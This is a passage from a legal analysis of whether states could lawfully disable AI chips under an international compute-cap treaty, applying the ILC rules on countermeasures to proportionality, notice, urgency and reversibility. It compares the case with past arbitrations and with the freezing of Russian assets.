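The injury "suffered" under Article 51 includes more than past damage. A breach of a disarmament treaty injures the other parties before any weapon has hurt anyone, and a training run may likewise have harmed nobody when it passes the cap. The air services award also supports counting more than material loss. If only past damage counted, the remaining states would have nothing to weigh against the lost computing time, and even the smallest shutdown would look excessive.

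The remaining states might prefer to multiply the size of the possible catastrophe by its probability. If a run had a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths, and few governments would hesitate to switch off some chips to prevent that. But nobody can measure such a probability, and the expected toll is large even when the probability is tiny. A tribunal that accepted this calculation would have to approve almost any response to almost any breach. Scher and colleagues report that many experts see around a 10 per cent chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction, but that figure covers AI as a whole and is little help in estimating the risk from one run.

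A tribunal would do better to treat the danger as part of the gravity of the breach and to examine the particular run. It could ask how far the run exceeded the cap, whether the state hid it, what the system could already do and how well the laboratory had secured the system. It should also consider that no reparation could undo a catastrophe, provided there is real evidence that this run might lead to one.

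The reasoning behind the cap would help the withdrawing state if its breach were small. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10^24 operations because they expect systems trained below that level with current algorithms to be safe, and they wanted a margin for better algorithms. A run at 1.1 times the cap uses up a little of that margin, while a run at 84 times the cap goes far beyond it. The larger breach would justify a longer or wider shutdown, but the remaining states would still have to explain why they needed to disable chips that were not used for the training.

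Negotiators can settle part of this question in the treaty text. The MIRI draft's definitions require the parties to assume that unauthorised AI development beyond the draft's training limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. A tribunal applying that rule would probably regard even slightly exceeding those limits as grave.

### What no breach excuses

Some measures are unlawful even if they are proportionate. The first exclusion in Article 50 is the threat or use of force. In 2007 a tribunal rejected Suriname's defence that its navy's threat against an oil rig, in waters that Guyana also claimed, was a lawful countermeasure. A remaining state therefore could not lawfully threaten to bomb a data centre to stop a training run. A command that merely halts chips is much less likely to count as force, but one that disables the cooling and starts a fire might.

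Article 50 also protects peremptory norms and humanitarian rules that prohibit reprisals, such as those against prisoners of war. Disabling chips in peacetime is unlikely to affect either. Diplomatic archives are protected too, so a remaining state could not lawfully wipe an embassy's files from a server in the same building as the chips.

Human rights are a more realistic obstacle. Suppose some of the 80,000 lawfully used chips run a system that reads hospital scans, and others check card payments for fraud. Chatham House finds general agreement that countermeasures may not affect the right to life, so shutting down the scan system could be unlawful if patients would die as a result. The payment system is less clear, because governments and lawyers disagree about which other rights are "fundamental". The commentary in *Countermeasures* cites the rule that no people may be deprived of its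 means of subsistence, and quotes a UN committee's distinction between pressure on a "governing elite" and suffering among the most vulnerable. A day of declined cards would probably not make the shutdown unlawful, but a month in which poor families could not buy food might.

The remaining state might reply that it owes no human rights duties to patients in another country. The European Court of Human Rights gave that argument some support in the Portuguese climate case. The Human Rights Committee interprets the right to life more broadly, as covering people abroad whom a state's activities affect directly and foreseeably. If the remaining state knew which chips served a hospital, it could hardly argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Even if it owed the patients no duty, a tribunal could consider their suffering when assessing proportionality under Article 51.

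Article V of the MIRI draft appears to offer some protection, because it asks parties to aim not to house AI chips with other computers, apart from supporting equipment. The rule is meant to make the chips easier to monitor. Scher and colleagues concede that it is not strictly necessary and might be inconvenient, since many data centres now house both. Separate buildings would protect a hospital's ordinary records if someone cut the power to an AI data centre, but would matter much less for a stop command, which reaches only the AI chips.

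The greater danger is to services that run on AI chips, which the draft allows to continue. The draft also lets the treaty's technical body require parties to move their chips into fewer sites, so each shutdown could affect more users. Scher and colleagues think data centres "can likely be shut down without much collateral damage". That may be true of a cluster used only for training, but less so of others as hospitals and banks come to rely on AI.

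The draft's register of chip clusters records the location and type of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and parties must update it at least every 90 days. They could also note in it which chips serve hospitals and other essential services, so that a remaining state could leave those running. The protected groups of chips would have to be small or have limited connections, because otherwise the withdrawing state could move its training run to them.

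Finally, a state taking countermeasures must still follow any dispute procedure that applies between it and the wrongdoer. The commentary treats the original breach and the lawfulness of the response as parts of one dispute. If the treaty allowed a tribunal to order the chips turned back on, the remaining state would have to obey, even if it thought the tribunal was wrong about the run. The parties could also require permission before anyone responds, as the World Trade Organization does before a member suspends trade concessions. Then a state that disabled chips without permission would break the treaty, even if it had chosen carefully which chips to disable.

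### Third states and private customers

A countermeasure excuses a breach only towards the wrongdoer. If the remaining state also breaks an obligation to a third state, it is still fully responsible to that third state. The commentary distinguishes this from harm to a third party's interests. When a state lawfully suspends a trade agreement, for example, companies may lose business or go bankrupt, but they have no complaint in international law unless the measure violated their own rights.

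Most foreign customers of the disabled data centres would therefore have no claim against the remaining state. If a Brazilian company rented some of the 80,000 chips, the shutdown would cost it money, but neither the company nor Brazil has a general right to uninterrupted service from another country's data centre. Brazil would have a better case if its tax office used those chips, because many governments consider interference with government functions a violation of sovereignty.

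A stop command could also reach the wrong country. Chatham House warns that cyber operations easily spill over into unintended targets, and it calls on states to take more precaution than usual when judging whether such operations are proportionate. If chips of the same model in a neighbouring country accepted the command, the remaining state would have interfered directly with the neighbour's infrastructure, and the withdrawing state's breach would not excuse that interference. The designers could reduce this risk by making each command valid only for listed serial numbers.

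The private owner of the cluster used for the training is in a weaker position than an innocent customer. Chatham House accepts that a countermeasure may affect privately owned devices if the wrongdoing state is using them to commit the breach. Disabling the cluster is slightly harder to justify if the state's only fault was failing to stop a private laboratory. But the remaining state would still be directing its measure at the government, and would be doing what the government should have done.

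Private companies sometimes have rights of their own, as the American producer did in *Corn Products* under the North American Free Trade Agreement. Data-centre owners in the withdrawing state would find it harder to rely on that decision, because an investment treaty usually protects foreign investors against the state where they have invested. The remaining state would not normally be where the owners had invested, since the chips it disabled would be abroad. An owner that had bought long-term chip licences from a company in the remaining state might argue that the licences were an investment there, but a tribunal could easily treat them as an ordinary purchase.

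The owner could also sue the chip company in a national court for breach of contract. A countermeasure excuses the remaining state's breach of its obligations to the withdrawing state, but a company that stops serving its customers on government orders is excused only if its contract or national law excuses it. A company selling chips with a remote lock would be wise to state in the contract that the chips may stop working if the buyer's government breaks the treaty.

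## Demand, notice and negotiation before chips are disabled

A state that remains in the treaty and has chosen a proportionate target, such as the one cluster doing the prohibited training run, must still follow Article 52 of the ILC Articles, which requires it to demand compliance, give notice of the countermeasures and offer to negotiate. These steps do little harm in a trade dispute that has already lasted for years. But a training run can pass the cap within hours, and a government that knows its chips are about to be disabled may be able to protect them.

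### The demand to comply

Paragraph 1(a) requires the injured state to call on the wrongdoer to stop the breach and make good the harm. This is the least controversial part of the article. The International Court of Justice listed such a demand among the conditions for countermeasures in the Danube case, and according to the commentary in *Countermeasures*, it appears to reflect general practice. A wrongdoer may not know it is in breach. If a private laboratory had started the run without telling its government, a demand would give the government a chance to stop the run, which would make disabling the chips unnecessary.

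The demand needs no special form. A diplomatic letter is enough, and according to Chatham House, even a very general condemnation might be enough, as long as it covers the act that the countermeasure responds to. A protest against the withdrawal in month 2 would therefore not count as a demand about a training run in month 8.

As worded, Article 52 requires a demand even in urgent cases, because its exception covers only the notice and the offer to negotiate. Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, one of the Commission's special rapporteurs on state responsibility, found in 1992 that states had occasionally frozen assets without a prior demand. He suggested that a demand would have been unnecessary in those cases because the two sides were already arguing over the breach. The requirement is easy to meet, and a two-sentence message sent a minute before the stop command might be enough. Chatham House points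 out that under an earlier draft of Article 52, a state in a hurry could act immediately after making its demand.

### Notice and an offer to talk

Under paragraph 1(b), the injured state must also notify the wrongdoer of any decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. This is meant to give the wrongdoer a chance to reconsider. The article sets no minimum period, and the commentary allows the state to send the demand and the notice at the same time. The state may also take countermeasures while talks continue.

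During the drafting, Ireland and the Czech Republic, like the United States, doubted that these duties were existing law. Commenting on the 1997 draft, they pointed to disagreements within the Commission and suggested that at least some of the procedural conditions were new. Case law gives the duty of advance notice only limited support. The air services tribunal thought a "genuine effort at resolving the dispute" should accompany countermeasures, but a state can make that effort after it has acted. Chatham House proposes a compromise in which notice is the general rule, but a state may skip it if a warning would defeat the measure and the two sides could still settle the dispute peacefully.

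A withdrawing state that had been warned could easily defeat a stop command. It could disconnect the cluster from outside networks so that the command never arrived, move the chips to a site that the remaining states had not found, or modify the chips' firmware, the built-in software that would carry out the command. A simpler problem with controlling chips remotely, Scher and colleagues note, is that owners could choose not to install firmware updates.

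Advance notice gives the owner much less chance to evade a shutdown if the chips need regular licences. Disconnecting the chips would not help the owner, because they would still stop when their current licences ran out. The owner could only try to save up licences or tamper with the hardware. A state that controls the licences therefore loses little by giving notice. The United States similarly lost little by telling Russia in advance about its New START countermeasures, which consisted of withholding its own data and access.

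### Where governments stand on notice

The *Countermeasures* entry in the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online reference work, collects governments' statements on cyber operations. The statements that discuss notice, or procedure more generally, fall roughly into five groups.

| Position on advance notice | Governments and year of statement |
|---|---|
| Required, with an exception for urgent measures | France and the Netherlands (2019), Italy and Switzerland (2021), Sweden (2022), Austria and the Czech Republic (2024) |
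| Required in general, but not if it would defeat the measure, reveal secret methods or be impractical | Norway (2021), Costa Rica and Denmark (2023) |
| No absolute duty | United Kingdom (2018 and 2021), Israel (2020) |
| Procedure needs adjusting or defining for cyberspace | Finland (2020), Canada (2022) |
| Doubtful whether the Commission's rules on countermeasures are custom at all | Brazil (2021) |

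The United States' position on notice is unclear. In 2020 the Defense Department's general counsel, Paul Ney, described notice as the "traditional view" but said that states disagreed about whether it was always necessary. The American statement of 2021 requires a demand, except in urgent cases, and does not mention a separate notice. China, by contrast, urged governments in 2017 to avoid introducing countermeasures into cyberspace at all.

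The Czech Republic has changed its position the most. It questioned some of the procedural conditions in the 1990s, but in 2024 it accepted that an injured state must give notice and offer to negotiate unless the matter is urgent. Ireland's 2023 statement omits notice, as do those of Germany, Japan and Russia.

The reasons for the exceptions to notice matter as much as the number of states in each group. The United Kingdom would skip notice when responding to a covert intrusion or when its response relies on secret cyber capabilities. Neither circumstance fits a kill switch that both governments have written into a treaty. Israel's argument fits better because it also rests on speed and on the risk that the other side "may thwart the action if it anticipates it".

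Governments have continued to publish their views on cyber law. Colombia did so in February 2025, according to Delerue's *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*. *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*, published by CADE, reports that Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea followed before the last session of a UN working group that year. According to a Council of Europe text, 35 states and two international organisations have now published views. Much of the recent debate has concerned whether states other than the injured one may take countermeasures. Delerue counts eleven governments that have addressed this question, six of them clearly in favour of some form of such countermeasures.

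The balance of state opinion on notice has probably not changed. More than 150 of the UN's 193 members have published no position, and a few new statements could not create a customary duty to give notice while the United Kingdom and Israel reject an absolute one. A state still in the treaty that disabled chips without notice would therefore have a reasonable argument, but a tribunal that followed Article 52 as written would still ask whether the measure was urgent.

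### How quickly a run passes the cap

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the cap, assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise, and chips that run at half their peak speed. That is 11,680 chip-days of work, which 100,000 chips would finish in just under three hours at the same efficiency. The earlier estimate of seven hours was based on slower arithmetic and chips that run at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

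Either figure is far shorter than the timetable for complaints in Article XI of the MIRI draft. Suppose another party complains and the Executive Council orders an inspection as soon as the run begins.

| Time since the run began | What the draft requires by then | Size of the run at the slower speed | Size of the run at the faster speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Inspectors must have access to the site | 3.5 times the cap | 9 times the cap |
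| 36 hours | The accused party must acknowledge the complaint | 5 times the cap | 13 times the cap |
| 5 days | The accused party must clarify | 17 times the cap | 43 times the cap |

Even the smaller cluster of 20,000 chips in the proportionality example would pass the cap after 14 to 35 hours, so the accused party could finish a prohibited run before its first reply was due. Scher and colleagues started from the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten-day limit for a clarification, shortened it to five days, and accept that it may need to be shorter still. The deadline would have to be an hour or two to keep a run from passing the cap.

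### When a measure is urgent

Article 52(2) allows urgent countermeasures without notice if they are necessary to preserve the injured state's rights. In the commentary's example, the wrongdoer could quickly withdraw its money from banks in the injured state, so a warning "might frustrate its own purpose". The exception protects both the right the wrongdoer violated and the right to take countermeasures.

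Both would be at risk in Version B. If the remaining state gave notice and waited 36 hours for an answer, the run would exceed the cap several times over, and the withdrawing state could use the time to disconnect the chips from the network. The case for acting without notice is therefore strong for a stop command, but weaker for refusing a licence, where a warning does less harm.

The exception also allows only limited measures. The commentary's examples are temporary stay orders and temporary asset freezes, which hold a situation in place while the two sides argue. Pausing the cluster for a few days is similar, but permanently disabling it goes further than is needed to protect the remaining state's rights, because the pause already does that. The safest course would be to send the demand, pause the cluster and deliver the notice and the offer of talks within the same hour. The remaining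 state would then have time to negotiate while the run is halted, before deciding on any longer measure.

Even in an urgent case, a state must know the facts before it takes countermeasures. Ney conceded that military lawyers often cannot tell, in the time available, whether a hostile cyber act is unlawful and which state is responsible, and that countermeasures are unavailable when they cannot. Two hours into a training run, a state still in the treaty might know only that a data centre was drawing a lot of power.

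The MIRI draft's approval rule would help here, because an unapproved run would be illegal within minutes, and the American and Chinese inspectors whose written approval it needs could report it almost immediately. If the remaining state sent its demand and notice ten minutes after the run started and set a one-hour deadline, the run would have reached at most 42 per cent of the cap when the deadline expired. But having that hour would also weaken the claim that there was no time for notice. To justify acting without notice, the remaining state would have to rely on the danger that the withdrawing state would isolate its chips during the hour.

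### A year of warning

The remaining states can less easily claim surprise once the withdrawing state has given notice. In Version B, they have known for eight months that it intends to leave, and they may suspect why. A tribunal would want to know why they did not write to it in month 2 to offer talks and to warn that, if it used chips for a run above the cap before month 12, they would disable those chips.

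Such a conditional warning might not satisfy Article 52. The withdrawing state could object that nobody can decide on a countermeasure before a breach. But paragraph 1(b) requires only that the notice come before the countermeasure, and an early warning gives that state more time to reconsider, which is the purpose of the notice. The remaining states would still have to send a demand once the illegal run had started.

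The other parties could fairly reply that, based on the notice of withdrawal, they expected a lawful run after month 12, not an illegal one in month 8. That explains why the date surprised them, but hardly why they had no plan. They might also argue that an early warning would have given the withdrawing state months to protect its chips. This is less convincing if the treaty itself provides for the kill switch, because a government planning to break the treaty would already have considered the switch. The MIRI draft also requires a party to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before it moves AI chips, so hiding them after a warning would be another breach.

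In Version C the remaining states have only a month between the announcement and the run, but that is enough time to send a written demand. A demand would not help in Version A, because the run breaches no treaty obligation.

The remaining states may also use the months before a breach to prepare, within limits. In its 2024 statement, Austria rejected the idea that the law of state responsibility can justify planting "logic bombs" (hidden code that someone can trigger later) in another state's networks before any wrongful act. This objection would apply to a kill switch installed secretly in month 3, but not to one that the withdrawing state had accepted when it imported the chips.

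### The draft's public statement

The MIRI draft requires a public statement in place of notice. Under Article XII(6), a party that takes a Protective Action must publish a Protective Action Statement when the action begins, or as soon as security permits. The statement must explain the purpose of the action, identify the activities and assets it targets, state the conditions for ending it, and promise to stop once the other state has met them.

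The statement is more informative than the notice in Article 52, which does not expressly have to name a target. A hospital renting chips in the same data centre could see from it whether its own were affected. But the statement may come after the chips have stopped, so the target government may have no chance to change course first. The statement also does not have to contain a demand or an offer to negotiate, although the conditions for ending the action would show what the acting state wanted.

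The parties may agree to this among themselves. A state relying instead on the law of countermeasures could add a demand to halt the run and an offer of talks to the statement, and deliver it to the withdrawing state's government before sending the stop command. A complaint under Article XI might also serve as the demand, since it sets out what the accused party is supposed to have done.

### When a court has the case

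Article 52(3) requires a state to suspend its countermeasures "without undue delay" if both the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both sides. So if the run is still going, the remaining state may keep the chips disabled while a court considers the case.

If a training run stopped only because someone disabled the chips, it may be unclear whether the run has ceased. The withdrawing state would say that no training is taking place, and the remaining state would answer that the run would restart as soon as the chips worked again. A public commitment not to resume, with inspectors on site to check it, would be better evidence that the run has ceased than an idle cluster would.

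This rule limits how far a state can use countermeasures to get a model deleted. If the withdrawing state has ended the run and a tribunal has the case, the remaining state must re-enable the chips, even though the model still exists. It would have to ask the tribunal for an interim order instead, perhaps one requiring the withdrawing state to lock the model away until the judgment. The same would apply in month 14 of Version B, once the exit had ended the breach.

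Two governments have described the limit even more strictly. The 2021 US statement requires a state to suspend countermeasures once the wrongful act has ceased, and does not mention a court. If the United States held to that wording, it could not keep the chips disabled after the run ended in order to have the model deleted. Denmark would allow countermeasures only while the other state "continues its illegal acts".

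Only some of the bodies that might hear the dispute would trigger the duty to suspend. The commentary covers any third-party procedure, whatever its name, but excludes political organs such as the Security Council. The MIRI draft's Executive Council looks more like a political organ than a court. A special tribunal would count only after the parties had appointed its members, which can take months.

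Under Article 52(4), the duty to suspend does not apply if the wrongdoer fails to take part in the proceedings in good faith, for example by refusing to appear or ignoring an interim order. The remaining state could then disable the chips again, unless the withdrawing state had used the interval to work out how to block the command.

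## Reversibility and the end of the measure

A remaining state that has demanded compliance, given notice and disabled a proportionate number of chips must also be able to turn them back on. Article 49(2) of the ILC Articles limits a countermeasure to not performing an obligation "for the time being". Under Article 49(3), the state must as far as possible choose a measure that lets it resume performing the obligation later, which excludes some ways of disabling chips. Article 53 requires the state to end the measure as soon as the wrongdoer has stopped its breach and made reparation.

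### What has to be reversible

The Commission based Article 49(3) on the law of treaties. Under Article 72 of the Vienna Convention, a state that suspends a treaty must not do anything in the meantime that would obstruct the treaty's resumption. Likewise, a state that takes a countermeasure must be able to resume performing its own obligation.

A state does not have to be able to undo every effect of a countermeasure. A government that blocks an airline's flights for a month can readmit them, but the airline never recovers that month's ticket sales. The Commission's commentary allows for such losses, saying that the duty to choose reversible measures is not absolute. Its example is the suspension of a duty to notify another state of an activity, because a notification is worthless once the activity is over. The United States withheld missile notifications of this kind under New START, yet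 described its measures as reversible.

Applied literally to chips, this distinction would let a state destroy them, which the commentary does not allow. A state that disables chips abroad is probably breaking its duty to respect the other state's sovereignty. If it burned out 20,000 chips on Monday and respected that sovereignty again on Tuesday, it would have resumed performance of its duty even though the chips were gone. The commentary warns that "inflicting irreparable damage" could amount to punishment, which a countermeasure may not be, and that a state may not create a situation that the wrongdoer can do nothing to put right.

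In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice also said that a countermeasure is meant to induce compliance and "must therefore be reversible". It did not decide whether Czechoslovakia had met this condition, because it had already found the diversion of the river disproportionate. The Court's wording is stricter than the Commission's "as far as possible", but the Court has never applied that wording to a set of facts. The Commission's version is therefore the more useful guide. Under it, a state that can choose between several lawful and effective measures should choose one that it can reverse.

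### From an expired licence to a burnt circuit

The ways of disabling chips differ mainly in what it would take to restore them. From the most to the least reversible, they are:

| Method | What restores the chips | What the owner loses for good | State of the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding a renewable licence | A new licence | Computing time | Proposed, no working prototype |
| Slowing the chips down | A new licence or command | Most of the computing time | Proposed for AI chips; a similar product exists for ordinary processors |
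| A stop command that can be lifted | A release command that reaches the chips | Computing time and unsaved work | Proposed, no working prototype |
| Destroying circuits | Replacement chips | The chips | Proposed, mainly as a defence against tampering |

Withholding a licence does the least lasting damage. The owner knows the expiry date in advance and can save its work, and a new licence restarts the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes such licences for an international system, compares them to a "controllable pause button". The measure is also easier to end because the licences need no network connection. The licensing authority could deliver a new one on a portable drive.

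A slowdown can be almost as easy to reverse. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip with an expired licence falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. The cluster of 20,000 chips in the proportionality example would then do the work of 200, and a new run on it would need about 145 days to reach the cap. That is longer than the four months left before the exit in Version B, so the slowdown would prevent the breach almost as well as a full stop. But it would not help innocent users much, since a hospital can hardly use a service that runs at a hundredth of its usual speed.

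A stop command is more abrupt. The owner may lose any unsaved work, and the chips restart only if a second command reaches them. If the owner has since disconnected them from outside networks, the remaining state may be unable to end the measure without the owner's help.

In the technical literature, permanent destruction is mainly a security feature. Ansari describes chips that blow microscopic fuses if someone breaks into their protective casing, and Scher and Thiergart describe a similar enclosure that destroys the chip. With such a design, a reversible stop could become permanent if the owner tried to break the lock. If the owner knew about the fuses, it would have caused most of the loss itself. But if the remaining state had concealed them, it could hardly call the measure reversible.

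None of these methods is ready for use against a treaty violator. Ansari's April 2026 survey rates hardware off-switches, remote slowdowns and on-chip metering as still needing research and development. It also rates remote disabling as politically "speculative", because many governments would refuse to give a foreign authority so much power over them. The closest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which unlocks features of a processor by licence. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about a secure processor added beside an existing chip, which they thought engineers could develop and test in less than two years.

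Two cruder methods already work. Cloud companies routinely suspend customers' accounts and can restore them just as easily, but this affects only rented chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the operator of a monitored facility can cut the power to all its chips from a single point, which they treat as a last resort. This is fully reversible, but it requires someone on site, and the remaining states would probably have nobody there after a hostile exit. If they attacked the power grid from abroad instead, they would cut power to homes and hospitals too.

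### A kill switch that works only once

The mutual kill switches that Scher and colleagues suggest would "permanently shut off the other's clusters". Using such a switch as a countermeasure would very probably be unlawful. A government that could also use multi-party licences would have to use those instead, because it could renew them later.

If the parties had built only the permanent switch, the acting state might argue that "as far as possible" requires nothing more. This argument is weak coming from a state that helped choose the design. It would also leave Article 53 with no practical effect, since the withdrawing state could halt the run, delete the model and pay compensation without regaining the use of any chip.

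Destruction is also harder to justify as proportionate. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about 500,000 dollars in 2025, so replacing the cluster of 20,000 would cost about 625 million dollars, more than twenty times the rental value lost in a 30-day pause.

Supporters of a permanent switch could answer that it deters more. A government might accept the risk of losing its chips for a month but not of losing them for good. During a long pause it could also study the lock and learn how to remove it, so a reversible measure may become less effective over time. These are good reasons for two governments to agree on a permanent switch in a treaty, which can authorise measures that the general law does not. But they do not make the switch a lawful countermeasure, because countermeasures may be used to press a state to comply, not to punish it in order to deter others.

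The draft's duty to give up large clusters before leaving is different, because the departing state would be removing or destroying its own chips, as it had agreed to do. If it refused, the other parties could take reversible measures to make it comply, but its refusal would not entitle them to destroy the chips.

### What restarting the chips does not restore

An interrupted training run is fairly easy to resume. Large clusters break down often, so laboratories regularly save copies of a half-trained model. Meta reported in 2024 that unexpected faults had interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. A stop command would therefore usually destroy only the work done since the last saved copy. The withdrawing state also could not demand that the others restore lost progress on a run it had no right to start.

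Lost time is more serious. A company that used the chips lawfully cannot recover the months in which they were off, and its customers may have left by the time they restart. The commentary permits losses of this kind, which nearly every countermeasure causes. But AI chips lose value quickly. Scher and colleagues put a chip's life at a few years. If a chip is useful for four years, a four-month pause takes about 8 per cent of its life and a two-year pause takes half. A long enough pause would amount to destruction, even if the chips still worked at the end.

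This gives "for the time being" a more definite meaning for chips than for most other targets. The remaining state should compare the length of its measure with how much life the hardware has left, and should need stronger reasons to continue as that life runs out.

The withdrawing state's trust in foreign chips may never return. A government whose data centres have been shut down once will want chips that no one else can disable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which studies agreements enforced by rules built into chips, says that a state able to make its own chips could leave such an agreement gradually by producing them without the controls. It describes the slow pace as a partial safeguard, because other states would have a chance to react. Few countries can make advanced chips, but China, the most likely to try, already has a growing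 industry.

The law does not treat lost trust as irreparable damage, since hardly any countermeasure would be lawful if it did. Lost trust is more of a practical problem for the remaining states. They may be able to disable a rival's chips effectively only once, so they would be unwise to do it over a run that barely exceeded the cap.

### The comparison with Russia's frozen assets

Governments have argued over a similar distinction since 2022, when Western states froze about 300 billion dollars of Russian state assets after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Many defend the freeze as reversible because Russia still owns the money and the governments can release it. Confiscation would transfer the money to someone else, and most lawyers who rely on Article 49 to defend the freeze find confiscation much harder to defend.

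Supporters of confiscation reply that money is replaceable, so a government that took it could later repay the same amount. But a state can pay for almost any damage. If a promise of later payment made a measure reversible, a state could destroy chips whenever it was willing to buy new ones, and Article 49(3) would rule out almost no countermeasures.

A better argument relies on the reparations Russia owes Ukraine. Firestone (2026), in *Belgium's 'Golden Goose' Is Keeping Billions From Ukraine*, contends that the only legal way to take Russia's own money is a "transfer" that pays down this debt. Russia would lose the money, but its debt would shrink by the same amount. The equivalent for AI would be a command that remotely deletes the illegally trained model, if the withdrawing state owes its deletion as reparation. Both measures go further than Article 49, which lets a state press the wrongdoer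 to make reparation but does not clearly let it collect the reparation itself. A deletion command would also be riskier than a transfer, because money taken by mistake can be repaid, while a model with no surviving copy would have to be trained again.

European governments have so far kept to the freeze on Russian assets. In December 2025 the EU replaced its six-monthly renewals with an indefinite freeze. An indefinite freeze is compatible with "for the time being" as long as Russia can still end it by complying. That winter Belgium, where a securities depository holds most of the assets, blocked a plan to base a loan to Ukraine on them, and the EU approved a 90-billion-euro loan that did not use them.

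In 2026, four member states renewed calls to use the frozen Russian assets, which Euronews' *Four EU countries renew push to use Russian assets to support Ukraine* (2026) puts at 210 billion euros. In September the European Commission was again studying ways to seize them, including a new entity that would take over about 200 billion euros, according to The Insider's *EU renews work on plan to use frozen €200 billion* (2026). But in November the EU's ambassador to Ukraine said that including the assets in talks on the next long-term budget "would make the discussion impossible", Shandra reports in *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table* (2026). The Commission instead proposed another loan, of 45 billion euros. EU leaders failed to agree on it after 14 hours of talks in late November, and the assets remained in dispute, according to Eyal's *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine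 hanging as $64b loan talks stall* (2026).

This history suggests that governments take seriously the line between holding an asset and confiscating it, even when they urgently need money. It is only modest evidence of what the law requires, because Belgium also feared lawsuits and Russian retaliation. The comparison with chips is also imperfect, because Russia could still recover the full sum in December 2026, after its money had been frozen for more than four and a half years, while AI chips disabled for that long would be nearly worthless.

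### When the chips must be turned back on

In Version B, suppose the remaining state pauses the cluster in month 8 to stop the illegal run. Once the withdrawal takes effect after month 12, the withdrawing state owes at most reparation for the earlier breach.

From that date the pause needs a different justification, though it does not automatically become unlawful. If the remaining state had asked only for an end to the run, it would have no demand left and would have to restart the chips at once. If it had also demanded that the model be deleted and the withdrawing state had refused, the remaining state could continue the pause to secure the deletion. It could not continue the pause merely to keep the withdrawing state from building AI that no treaty now forbids. In Version C the same change happens after 12 months, unless the defective notice was void and the cap still applies.

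A government might demand deletion only as a pretext for keeping the chips off, but tribunals do examine such motives. In *Archer Daniels Midland*, the tribunal found that Mexico had adopted its soft drink tax to protect Mexican sugar producers, not to make the United States comply with its obligations. A tribunal could reach a similar conclusion if the remaining state added a new demand each time the withdrawing state met one, or if its ministers said publicly that the chips would stay off until the rival gave up advanced AI.

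The size of the claim also limits the length of the pause. If the run on the 20,000-chip cluster ended just after it passed the cap, it would have used about $1.4 million worth of computing. Keeping the cluster off costs its owner about twenty times that amount each month. The gravity of the breach also counts, so these figures are not decisive, but a pause of many months would be hard to defend over so small a run.

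The two sides may disagree about whether the withdrawing state has complied. In 2008 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body considered such a dispute over a European import ban on beef from cattle treated with hormones. The United States and Canada had responded to the ban by imposing extra duties on European goods. The European side amended its rules and said that it now complied. The Appellate Body cited Article 53 to support its view that countermeasures may continue until the state has stopped the wrongful act by "fully complying".

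The remaining state would therefore not have to restart the chips merely because of an announcement that the model is gone. But if the announcement is true, keeping the chips disabled after that is unlawful, even if the remaining state doesn't believe it. The remaining state cannot insist on proof that no copy exists anywhere, or the measure would never end. It would do better to say at the outset what evidence it will accept, such as deletion in front of inspectors and access to the laboratory's storage records.

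Under the MIRI draft, Protective Actions must stop when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased, when the target state has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the relevant chips or facilities, or when the acting state decides that the threat has passed. Under Article 53, by contrast, countermeasures must stop as soon as the target state has complied with its obligations, so slow certification would not excuse a delay.

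If a multi-party licence requires several governments to approve the chips' operation, one of them can keep the chips off even after the others have accepted that the withdrawing state has complied. Ansari lists the unresponsive signatory among the open problems with multi-party control of training runs. A government that withheld its approval without a valid claim of its own would be responsible for the continued shutdown, but the chips would stay off.

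Negotiators could avoid some of these problems with a stop command that lapses after, say, seven days unless the acting state renews it. That state would have to reconsider its reasons every week, and the chips would restart by default if it had none. But a withdrawing state that blocked one renewal could resume its run.
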